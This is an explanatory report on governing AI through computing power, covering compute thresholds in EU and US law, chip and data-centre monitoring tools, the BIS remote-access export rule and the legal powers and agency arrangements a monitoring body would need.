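# Institutions and expert teams for governing AI through computing power

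## What computing power reveals, and what it leaves to institutions

Companies build advanced AI systems by training them, which means adjusting billions of numbers inside a program, called a model, as it processes very large amounts of data. Training runs on AI chips, which are processors designed or mostly used for this work. Developers install them by the tens of thousands in data centres. Compute is the usual name for the computing power used to train and run AI systems. Its unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOPs it uses.

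Governing AI through compute means using computing hardware as a point of oversight. A government might require developers to report very large training runs, keep a record of who holds the chips, or inspect data centres. The European Union and three US states already have laws that attach duties to AI models according to the compute used to develop them. A chip count or usage report is useful only if an institution has the authority to demand it, the staff to interpret it and the power to act on it.

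### Why regulators look at chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) is the standard statement of the case for using compute as a regulatory lever. Its nineteen authors came from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, and they acknowledge 2018 work by T. Hwang as a forerunner. Their argument starts from the observation that models tend to improve predictably as developers train them with more compute. The compute behind notable systems had by then doubled about every six months, a 350-million-fold increase in 13 years. *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI's inputs, shows that this growth has continued, with compute for leading language models increasing fivefold a year since 2020.

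The rest of the argument concerns feasibility, and it rests on four properties of the hardware.

Large collections of chips need industrial buildings, cooling and tens of megawatts of electricity, so outsiders can detect them. Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it, and while one party uses a chip's capacity nobody else can. Anyone with access to the chips can easily count them and look up their speed. Few firms make them. In 2024 one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactured most of the world's advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML could supply, and Nvidia designed over 90% of the graphics processors in data centres.

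Nvidia's lead matters less to a regulator than it did, because large buyers now have their own chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined computing power of two million Nvidia H100s, the field's common yardstick. A regulator now has to follow several designers, but the list is still short. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* covers five major vendors, Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held around 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

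The other ingredients of AI lack these properties. Anyone can copy a dataset, an algorithm or a finished model at almost no cost. Sastry and colleagues give the example of the RSA encryption algorithm, which the US government tried and failed to restrict access to in the 1970s. Skilled people are hard to count, and their civil liberties rightly limit any attempt to control them.

The authors expect any regime to include rules on the use of AI, but they give two reasons why regulators cannot address only harmful uses and leave production alone, as they do with most products. First, a copy of a model runs on few chips, so nobody can reliably find every copy, especially a stolen one. Second, some harms would spread well beyond the place of use. For example, once a model has produced the design for a pathogen, that design can travel anywhere.

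They also acknowledge that training compute is only a rough proxy for what a model can do, and that a small specialised model may be dangerous even if it was trained with very little compute. Monitoring can also expose private and commercial information and concentrate power in whoever does the monitoring. Their first guardrail is therefore to leave small-scale and non-AI computing alone.

### One training run, seen from outside

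This example shows what a legal figure such as 10²⁶ FLOP means in hardware. It assumes a chip with a theoretical speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second and 40% utilisation, meaning that the chip achieves 40% of that speed in practice.

- Useful work per second: 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁴ operations.
- Useful work per day: 4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations.
- Chip-days for the run: 10²⁶ ÷ (3.5 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 2.9 million.

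A developer with 100,000 such chips would finish in about 29 days. With 10,000 chips, the run would take about 290 days, which is close to the practical limit. Epoch AI expects, for economic reasons, that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP therefore makes commercial sense only with roughly 10,000 or more chips of this speed, and a regulator interested in such runs can ignore most smaller owners, provided that they do not pool their chips.

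This estimate depends on the number format. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic and twice as many in 8-bit. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses the 8-bit rate because, to the institute's knowledge, most leading training runs now use 8-bit arithmetic. At that rate, the same run needs about 1.5 million chip-days. The largest known site by compute, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.1 million H100s according to Epoch AI's data-centre listing and 1.5 million according to its trends dashboard. If all of that capacity could work on a single run at 40% utilisation, the site would pass 10²⁶ FLOP in about a day. An inspector is unlikely to be there during so short a run, so oversight of the biggest sites has to depend on records that remain afterwards.

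An outsider can start to estimate how many chips a data centre holds from its electricity use. Sastry and colleagues use a figure of 10.2 kilowatts for a server with eight H100s, so 100,000 chips draw more than 125 megawatts before cooling and networking, and 10,000 draw about 13. Epoch AI locates sites from news reports and satellite images, identifying AI data centres by their combination of rows of cooling fans, backup generators and an electrical substation. Its analysts estimate power from the number of fans, then check the estimate against air-quality permits and company statements. For the OpenAI site at Abilene, Texas, estimates from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and the analysts settled on 147.

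This is good evidence about buildings, though not perfect. By the institute's own analysis, 80% of its power estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. It once estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, which was impossible for a building of that size, because its analysts had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Coverage is the larger gap. On 3 December 2026 the database held an estimated 46% of the world's AI compute, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%, and the institute warns that many sites below 100 megawatts are missing. The 13-megawatt version of the example run, which runs slowly on few chips, is well below that size, so outsiders would probably miss it.

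Even a perfect picture of the site leaves the most important questions unanswered. The chips may be training a new model or serving an old one to customers, and Sastry and colleagues note that most AI compute goes to serving. The tenant is often secret because developers rent capacity under private contracts, and Epoch AI finds that much of the world's AI compute is not used by the top laboratories. Power readings do not settle whether a model is being trained. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that climate simulation or financial modelling can produce similar readings, and that nobody has published a false-alarm rate for detecting training by its power draw. A picture of the site also cannot show a model's training data, purpose or abilities.

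Outsiders can estimate training compute from a finished model, but only roughly. When a developer discloses no details, Epoch AI infers the compute from the model's scores on standard tests. On models whose true compute it knew, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and by more than four in one case. In 2025 the institute counted 33 models at or above the legal threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and another 22 that it could neither include nor rule out. Because outsiders cannot tell whether those 22 models meet the threshold, applying it requires someone with the right to ask the developers.

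### The tools

Several instruments can narrow these gaps.

- Compute thresholds attach a legal duty to any model, developer or data centre above a stated amount of compute, and so keep the burden off everyone below it.
- Usage reports are statements to an authority about large training runs, from developers or from compute providers, the companies that own AI chips and rent out their use. Providers already hold much of the information for billing, including chip-hours, chip types and power draw.
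- A chip registry records who holds which AI chips and where. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international one.
- Know-your-customer checks oblige a provider to establish who its customer is, who owns that customer and what the service is for. A customer can get round them by spreading a job over several providers, unless the providers or a regulator compare notes.
- Location verification is a technical check that a chip is in the country where its owner says it is, for example by timing its replies to a known server.
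- On-site inspection is the work of an inspectorate, a body whose staff visit sites and examine equipment and records. Inspectors can look inside the building, which no satellite can.
- Activity recorders are devices on or beside the chip that log how much work it does.

These monitoring methods are at very different stages of readiness. Ansari rates provider billing records as usable today. Software that separates AI training from other work by its pattern of power and network use has reached 95% accuracy across ten types of model when users cooperate, but nobody has systematically tested it against people trying to fool it. Activity recorders are furthest from ready. The H100 contains counters that track its operations, but engineers built them for debugging, and an owner can reach them through the chip's control software. Ansari cites an estimate that developing a recorder fit for regulation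 would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to carry it. A body that starts work now will have to rely on paper records and visits.

### The thresholds now in force

Of these tools, legislators have adopted thresholds most readily. On 27 July 2026, after that summer's amendments, the official text of the EU's AI Act in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* still set the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. The law presumes that a model above this threshold poses "systemic risk", and the European Commission can also designate a model below it. Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* explains that a model starts to count as general-purpose at a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP.

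In the United States, California, New York and Illinois all use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. New York's law counts "integer or floating-point operations" and covers only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come*. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with the first requirement for annual outside audits, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. There is no federal threshold. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reports that a recent executive order created a voluntary scheme for "frontier models" and left the director of the National Security Agency to set the figure.

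| Law | Training compute | What it triggers | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | 10²³ FLOP | Documentation and copyright duties | Commission can enforce since 2 August 2026 |
| EU, systemic risk | Over 10²⁵ FLOP | Risk assessment, security, incident reports | Number unchanged; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ | Safety and transparency duties, incident reports | In force since 1 January 2026 |
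| New York, RAISE Act | Over 10²⁶ | Similar duties, for developers with revenue above $500 million | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Over 10²⁶ | Similar duties, plus annual audits | First duties 1 January 2027, most from 1 January 2028 |
| US federal order | None stated | Voluntary scheme | Number left to the NSA director |

All these numbers are totals over a whole training run. A threshold for a data centre has to use speed instead, and people easily confuse the two. The US order of 2023, which the government revoked in January 2025, had one threshold of each kind. Besides its rule for models, it required reports on clusters with fast networking that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second, as Ansari describes. Reaching that speed takes 100,000 of the chips in the worked example. Separate export rules, such as the US rule of November 2026, govern where chips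 may go, and US rules rate chips by a measure of speed called total processing performance (TPP).

### From a measurement to a decision

It takes eight jobs to turn a number in a statute into a change in what a company does. Somebody has to define the rule, register the hardware, collect reports, verify them, decide what the findings mean, enforce the decision, hear appeals and revise the rule. One body can do several of these jobs, but each job needs someone responsible for it.

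Whoever defines the rule must also define how to count compute. Otherwise, each developer will choose the method that suits it. A developer might leave out later rounds of training, for instance, or the compute used to run a larger model that produces training data for a smaller one. Two companies' figures may then measure different things, even if the number in the rule is well known.

Without a register of hardware, an authority hears only from the companies it already knows. Trade figures suggest that it could miss a large number of chips. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports, a mismatch that Epoch AI considers consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. The researchers found the gap only because both customs services had kept records. A register lists chips but not how they are used, so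 someone must also collect reports on their use. Otherwise, the authority has only overhead images of data centers. Collecting reports also creates a security risk, since Sastry and colleagues warn that a file of companies' compute figures would be a prime target for spies.

Verification means establishing with independent evidence that a party's statement about its chips or their use is true, and it is the weakest step in the chain today. Ansari compared the EU, the US and the UK and found that all three relied on figures supplied by the companies, with no independent technical means of checking them. Satellite images can help. Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends them as a check on permits and company publications, neither of which is enough alone. However, the images cannot confirm what a run consisted of. Without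 verification, a dishonest developer can file a false form and escape the burden that the rule places on honest developers.

A discrepancy does not prove a violation, because an analyst can be wrong by a wide margin in good faith, as the Wisconsin error shows. Someone with authority has to weigh the evidence, ask for more and reach a finding that the law recognises. If nobody does this job, reports pile up unread, or an analyst's suspicion becomes an accusation that nobody has tested.

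The EU's duties for general-purpose AI models applied from August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate, order corrections or impose fines until 2 August 2026, as Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. For that year, compliance was in effect voluntary. On 29 August the AI Office, the Commission's unit for the AI Act, sent its first formal requests for information, within four weeks of the powers taking effect. One set went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data and had stayed out of informal talks, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If answers about a model are insufficient, the office can then evaluate the model.

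The authority will sometimes make mistaken findings against companies. If companies cannot appeal, those findings stand, and every firm has a reason to disclose as little as it can. Mondaq's *The EU AI Act* describes the safeguards on the AI Office's powers to inspect and fine, which include rights of defence, access to the file and review by the EU's Court of Justice.

The eighth job is revising the threshold, which is easy to put off because it rarely seems urgent. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technology makes that necessary. In April 2026 experts and EU governments were pressing for an update. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models would soon cross the threshold, which was based on 2023 technology, and the Commission had not committed to changing it. An outdated threshold covers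 models that nobody meant to include, and the few staff who should be watching the largest models have to examine those as well.

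## Giving a monitoring body legal powers

Each of those jobs needs its own legal power. Officials with a right to collect reports, for example, may have no right to enter the building the reports describe. Where a power comes from affects how quickly a government can create it, how far it reaches and how easily a later government can take it away.

Most of the examples below come from three sources of legal authority. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required reports from AI developers and data-centre owners. The EU wrote its AI Act specifically for AI. US export law has a much wider purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, used it in November 2026 to restrict the computing power that data centres abroad rent to Chinese companies.

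### The powers and their limits

The body first needs the power to require registration and regular reports, because companies with the most to hide can decline to report if reporting is voluntary. A statute or regulation normally creates this duty and specifies who must report what, and when. Article 52 of the AI Act, for instance, gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission after a model meets the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Data-centre owners can face similar duties. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their imports of graphics processors and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Lawmakers usually apply such duties only above a size threshold and guarantee confidentiality for trade secrets.

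Companies write their own reports, so officials need the power to demand invoices, job logs, customer files and other records to check them. US agencies can subpoena these records where their statute allows it, as the export statute does. The Supreme Court held in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) that a business must generally have the chance to contest a demand for its records before it faces a penalty for refusing. In the EU, Article 91 of the AI Act requires the Commission to give the legal basis, purpose and deadline of each request. National borders are a greater obstacle than these procedural rules, because a US subpoena has little force against a foreign operator with no American assets.

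Courts supervise entry to premises more closely than demands for documents. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the US Supreme Court held that workplace-safety inspectors need a warrant if the owner refuses them entry, although it has allowed exceptions for a few closely regulated trades. The EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance requires member states to let product-safety authorities enter business premises and inspect without notice. The AI Act's articles on general-purpose models, as adopted in 2024, contain no such right.

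Without some right of entry, nobody can confirm that the machines in a building match the recorded list. Inspectors working abroad need the host government's consent. BIS officers make "end-use checks", visits to confirm that exported goods are where the buyer said they would be, but some governments block them. Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Industries* (2022) describes a policy, adopted in October 2022, under which BIS automatically considers companies for its restricted lists if their government prevents a check. Private contracts can provide some of the missing access. In *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the law firm Katten advises data-centre owners to secure rights to audit, suspend and terminate customers.

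An inspector who finds the right number of chips may still not know how fast they are. TPP, the US measure of chip speed, comes from manufacturers' performance claims, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. A body that cannot test equipment has to accept those claims. One solution is to make testing a condition of a licence, as BIS did in January 2026 for certain chips going to China. The rule, published in the Federal Register, also required buyers to screen for unauthorised remote users. Congress has considered a related check on the location of exported chips in the Chip Security Act.

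The EU's testing power covers models rather than chips. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a model through its programming interface or source code, and can appoint independent experts to do so. These tests can expose valuable company secrets, so testers must normally keep what they learn strictly confidential.

The body must also be able to stop a shipment or service quickly, because a very large training run can be over in a day and a penalty months later would not undo it. BIS can refuse a licence, detain goods and bar named companies from receiving US technology. In urgent cases it can cut off a company's exports for up to 180 days without first hearing from the company, which can then appeal. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Time limits and quick appeals are needed because such orders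 can ruin a business on mistaken evidence.

Fines larger than the likely gain deter violations that nobody is present to stop. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 set the maximum civil penalty at a fixed sum, originally $300,000, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A seller could therefore be fined $50 million for an illegal shipment worth $25 million. The EU's AI Act caps fines for developers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. Both laws give the company a hearing before it is fined, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine under the AI Act. A body that cannot fine has few options between a warning and a ban, and officials will hesitate to ban a company for a minor violation such as filing a form late.

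The body also needs permission to share data with other agencies and countries, because rules that protect companies' secrets can otherwise forbid it. The US Trade Secrets Act, for example, makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose business secrets without legal authority. A statute therefore has to specify who may receive the data and what they may do with it. Without permission to share, officials cannot combine reports from two countries to catch a customer who has split a large computing job between providers.

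### Executive Order 14110

The executive order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute for mobilising industry that also lets the president demand information from companies. Its reporting duties applied to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The developers had to report

- training under way or planned, and the security around it;
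- who held the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and how they protected them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to defeat a model's safeguards.

Owners of clusters above the order's speed threshold had to report where each cluster was and how much computing power it had.

This legal basis can be used quickly. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to impose the duties, and Congress did not have to vote. In September 2024 BIS proposed a regulation that would have made the reports quarterly, but it had not finalized the regulation when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, ending the reporting scheme after less than 15 months.

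The Defense Production Act remained in force after the revocation, so another president could restore the reporting requirement and a later one could revoke it again. Companies therefore have little reason to build reporting systems that will take years to justify their cost. No court decided whether a statute about defence production can support permanent oversight of a commercial industry.

### The EU AI Act

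The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Act's rules on general-purpose models took more than five years to become enforceable. But only new legislation can remove the resulting duties, so a change of leadership cannot quickly cancel them.

Under the Act, the Commission can request information from a developer, evaluate its models, issue orders and impose fines. The AI Office's requests in August used the mildest of these powers. The Commission can fine a developer for ignoring a request or answering it misleadingly, without having to prove that the developer's model is dangerous.

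A developer's location limits the Act less than it limits a subpoena. The Act applies to developers anywhere in the world who place a model on the EU market, and most of those outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. The EU can refuse developers who do not cooperate access to a large market.

However, the Act leaves a large gap in monitoring compute because its powers over general-purpose models apply to the companies that develop them. A cloud company that only rents out chips has no duty under those articles to register its hardware or identify its customers. The AI Office therefore learns about compute mostly from the developers whose figures it needs to check.

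### Export law and the AI Diffusion Rule

The Export Control Reform Act lets the US government require a licence to export a controlled item, re-export it from one foreign country to another, or transfer it within a foreign country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also applies these controls to many chips that foreign factories make with US technology, so it can impose conditions on a chip that has never been in the United States.

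Its first attempt to build a worldwide system on this statute was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which required a licence to send advanced chips, or the weights of the most advanced closed models, to any country. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes exceptions for chips sent to buyers in a group of close allies and for small orders elsewhere, up to 26.9 million TPP per customer per year, or about 1,700 H100 chips. Many countries outside the group of allies faced national caps. The rule also restricted some chip rentals to Chinese AI developers by presuming that the rentals would lead to an illegal export of model weights, according to Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster*.

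Companies were due to start complying on 15 May 2025. That month BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime, but it did not say what would replace it (Mondaq, *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*). BIS formally rescinded the rule 18 months later.

An agency can drop a rule by press release, but companies remain unsure what still applies until it amends the regulations. In this case, BIS had moved an older licence requirement into the same part of the regulations as the paused rule, and some exporters apparently thought the pause covered both. BIS issued guidance on 31 May 2026 to correct them. Sales to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China still needed a licence, even if the chips were going to Singapore or Malaysia (National Law Review, 2026).

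### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips, but they appeared to be free to rent them in other countries. Data centres in Southeast Asia grew to meet the demand. BIS wrote in Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that its new rule would stop companies from circumventing export restrictions this way. The same announcement credits the drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council. The rule itself, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. (An executive order has replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official usage, so the text refers to "SI" chips.)

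The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States if the sender knows that the site provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to covered companies. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

TPP is a chip's peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Aggregate TPP is the sum over a group of chips. For the H100, the calculation is

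- TPP of one chip: 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second × 8 = 15,832.
- Chips needed to reach the threshold: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96.

The 758th chip therefore takes a data centre over the threshold. National Law Review gives equivalents for newer hardware.

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
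| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB300 rack (72 chips) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

This is a low threshold. At 40% utilisation and the 8-bit rate, 758 H100s would take about 190 days to perform 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and more than five years to perform 10²⁶. They fit in 95 servers, which draw only about one megawatt before cooling. Satellite surveys will miss a site that small, so BIS has to depend on what sellers and operators disclose. The threshold is also based only on computing speed, not on how long the customer rents the chips.

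An operator might try to stay below the threshold by splitting its chips among several buildings. Suppose it rents 400 H100s to Chinese companies at each of two sites. Each site provides about 6.3 million TPP, but together they provide 12.7 million. BIS counts them together if they are "linked data centers", meaning their networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single whole. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that both physical and digital links count. A customer who rents from two unconnected companies could still avoid this test.

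A licence may also be necessary if a data centre serves an intermediary, such as a company in Singapore that trains models for a Chinese firm or supplies them to it, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

BIS cannot easily force a foreign data centre operator to hand over customer files, so it requires exporters to obtain information about the operator's know-your-customer checks, including whether covered persons own or control any of its customers. If the operator refuses or cannot answer, BIS treats that as "a red flag that presumptively provides you with 'knowledge'" of a prohibited use. The exporter must then resolve the doubt or apply for a licence. The operator has an incentive to cooperate because it may otherwise lose its supply of chips.

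The duty continues after delivery. If a data centre starts serving covered companies above the threshold, BIS counts the change of use as a transfer within the country, which needs a licence even if the operator had no part in the original import. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that suppliers who ship without a licence must warn recipients about this rule. BIS can also act on intelligence about one site without writing a new rule, by notifying an individual company that it needs a licence.

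An exception covers data centres that provide computing power only for "commercial recommender systems", such as those that rank products in an online shop. The supplier must report the arrangement to BIS, and the exception does not cover systems that generate new content.

A separate part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their use, because BIS sees a high risk that buyers there will divert them. When it reviews applications, BIS considers how well each country runs its own export controls and cooperates on enforcement, which gives these governments a reason to share data with Washington. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists the penalties BIS may consider for governments that tolerate evasion, including import restrictions and a lower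 status in the export-control system.

Recipients with a US headquarters or US ultimate parent are exempt from this country-based requirement if the supplier files monthly reports. These are due by the first business day of the following month, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Each report must identify the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the end users, the product, its total processing performance (TPP), the quantity and the date. The reporting duty also covers later re-exports and transfers, so over time BIS could combine the reports with licence applications to build a partial chip registry for the five countries.

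Data centres already serving covered companies above the threshold have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". This transition is poorly drafted. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS does not say which prohibition the licence would lift. Katten finds that the rule's preamble requires a licence for recommender systems after 90 days, although its operative text exempts them.

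### The dispute over BIS's authority

BIS had long held that renting out computing capacity fell outside its rules. It gave this advice in January 2009 and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned that "the service provider is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology" to the customer. For example, when a person in Beijing uses a chip in Malaysia, the results are sent to Beijing but the chip stays in Malaysia.

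The agency then supported a bill to change this, the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the export statute to cover remote access to controlled technology through the cloud. Li (2026) reports in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* that the House of Representatives passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in mid-January. The Senate has not passed it, and it will lapse if it is not enacted before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. BIS issued its rule without waiting for the bill.

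The reading that supports the rule is that BIS is regulating shipments of chips and changes in their use, both of which the regulations already cover, and that the rental service is only its reason for doing so. BIS has always been able to refuse a licence because of what a buyer will do with an item, and renting computing power to a Chinese company is one use of a chip. BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls".

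Since 2023, BIS regulations have required a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. In the preamble to the new rule, BIS interprets these words to include exports to a third country if a Chinese company buys the chips or remotely uses more than half of the data centre's computing power. Under this interpretation, some existing rental arrangements were already illegal before the new rule, and BIS advises the companies involved to disclose them voluntarily.

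Those who doubt the rule can point to what BIS wrote in October 2023, when it introduced the words "for an entity". BIS expressed concern about Chinese companies renting computing power and said that it "continues to evaluate how it may approach this through a regulatory response", as Mondaq reports. It would have had little reason to say this if the rule it was issuing had already solved the problem. BIS's support for the bill raises the same doubt, and WilmerHale infers that the agency apparently thought it needed a change in the statute. Supporters of the rule could reply that agencies often ask for explicit authority simply to avoid a lawsuit. That is true, but it does not explain the advice of 2009 and 2014.

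The rule looks strongest for chips shipped after 19 November 2026, because there BIS is placing a condition on exports, as it ordinarily does. It is weaker for chips that were already installed, because the only event that could count as a transfer is a new customer logging in. The claim about past rentals is weakest, because companies could rely on BIS's published advice. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's statements about past deployments "significant but contestable".

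A company may struggle to get a court ruling before it has to comply. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from the usual law on judicial review of agencies, so a judge may not consider the question until somebody contests a penalty. Until then, cautious operators will probably turn Chinese customers away, while others will keep serving them.

Because the rule applies only to exports, it also does not restrict a Chinese company that rents chips in a data centre inside the United States, according to National Law Review. Only a law that covers the computing service itself would close both gaps.

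### Clauses for a founding statute

A legislature creating a monitoring body can avoid many of these problems by including the following clauses in the statute.

- **Computing services.** State that the law covers renting out computing power as well as selling or moving chips. BIS lacked such a clause and has had to argue that a change of customer is a transfer of hardware.
- **Counting rules.** Define how to add up compute across linked sites, and say whether several customers' shares count together and whether short rentals count. Operators will otherwise choose the interpretation that keeps them below the threshold.
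- **Registration and reports.** Place duties on chip owners and compute providers as well as developers, so that the body has a second source against which to check a developer's figures.
- **Records.** Set a minimum period for keeping them and allow the body to presume a violation if a company refuses to produce them. Give the company a way to rebut the presumption, because some operators will be unable to answer for innocent reasons.
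- **Entry.** Provide for inspections with a warrant and say when inspectors may come without notice. Courts are more likely to uphold a search if the legislature has already set its limits.
- **Testing.** Let the body test chips and models or appoint outside experts to do so, under a duty of confidentiality. It would otherwise depend on manufacturers' and developers' own figures.
- **Stop orders.** Allow the body to halt a shipment or service at once, for a fixed period that only a further decision can extend. Large training runs can finish before an ordinary proceeding begins.
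- **Penalties.** Tie the maximum fine to turnover or the value of the transaction, since a fixed sum becomes trivial for the largest companies. Make a false report an offence in itself, so that the body can punish deception without proving further harm.
- **Data sharing.** Name the agencies and foreign authorities that may receive information, restrict what they may do with it and punish leaks. Companies will resist disclosure if they expect their secrets to spread.
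- **Foreign operators.** Make access to chips or to the domestic market conditional on answering questions. The body cannot send inspectors into another country without its consent, but it can restrict what domestic companies supply.
- **Appeals.** Guarantee review by a court within a set time and specify whether an order stays in force meanwhile. A company should not have to break the law in order to find out what it means.
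- **Start dates.** Bring duties and enforcement powers into force together. A gap like the EU's leaves companies with duties that nobody can enforce.
- **Past conduct.** Apply new duties only to future conduct, with a transition period for existing contracts. Companies will stop relying on official advice if the agency can reverse it retroactively.
- **Replacement of rules.** Keep existing duties in force until the body formally amends or repeals them. The 18 months between the announcement and the formal end of the AI Diffusion Rule left exporters unsure what the law required.

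## Dividing the work among government agencies

Even if a legislature passes all of those clauses, they may have no effect, because the agency with a power may not want to use it or may never receive the information that would prompt it to. Someone has to decide which agency does each of the eight jobs.

### Which jobs belong together

Registering hardware, collecting reports and interpreting the findings fit well in one agency, because these tasks use the same files and every handover between agencies takes time and needs legal permission. Verification requires both inspectors with legal authority to enter a building and engineers who can read a job log, and most governments employ them in different agencies. Appeals have to go to someone outside the agency that made the decision.

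| Job | Who should hold it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Define the rule | Lead agency, advised by a technical institute | Staff who apply a rule learn where companies misread it |
| Register hardware | Lead agency, using customs and energy records | Customs officers and grid companies already see chips and large loads arrive |
| Collect reports | Lead agency | It can compare each report with the register |
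| Verify | Lead agency's inspectors with the institute's engineers | Entry takes legal authority, and logs take expertise |
| Decide | One named official in the lead agency | The company and the courts need to know whose decision it is |
| Enforce | Lead agency for fines and stop orders, prosecutors for crimes | Criminal cases need stronger proof and take longer |
| Hear appeals | A court or independent tribunal | An agency is a poor judge of its own mistakes |
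| Revise the rule | Lead agency, which must answer a regular public recommendation from the institute | A busy agency will otherwise put revision off |

Most of the table depends on the choice of lead agency, and governments have four main options.

### Four arrangements

The United States comes closest to putting its export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), in charge. BIS already issues licences, investigates violations, imposes fines and posts officers abroad, and under the remote-access rule of November 2026 it will also receive reports on some chip shipments. This arrangement can start sooner than any other. But export law covers goods that leave the country or change hands abroad. A company that buys chips in Texas and trains a model on them there has exported nothing, and when BIS planned in 2024 to collect reports on domestic training runs, it had to rely on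 the Defense Production Act. BIS also belongs to a department that promotes trade, so its political head may have reasons to be lenient with a large exporter.

In Britain, Japan and Canada, a technical institute does the testing and companies take part voluntarily. A minister can set up such an institute without legislation and recruit engineers who would not join an enforcement agency. Companies may also speak more freely to people who cannot fine them. But the institute cannot compel a company that refuses to take part. An institute set up without legislation can also lose its leaders, budget or independence under the next minister.

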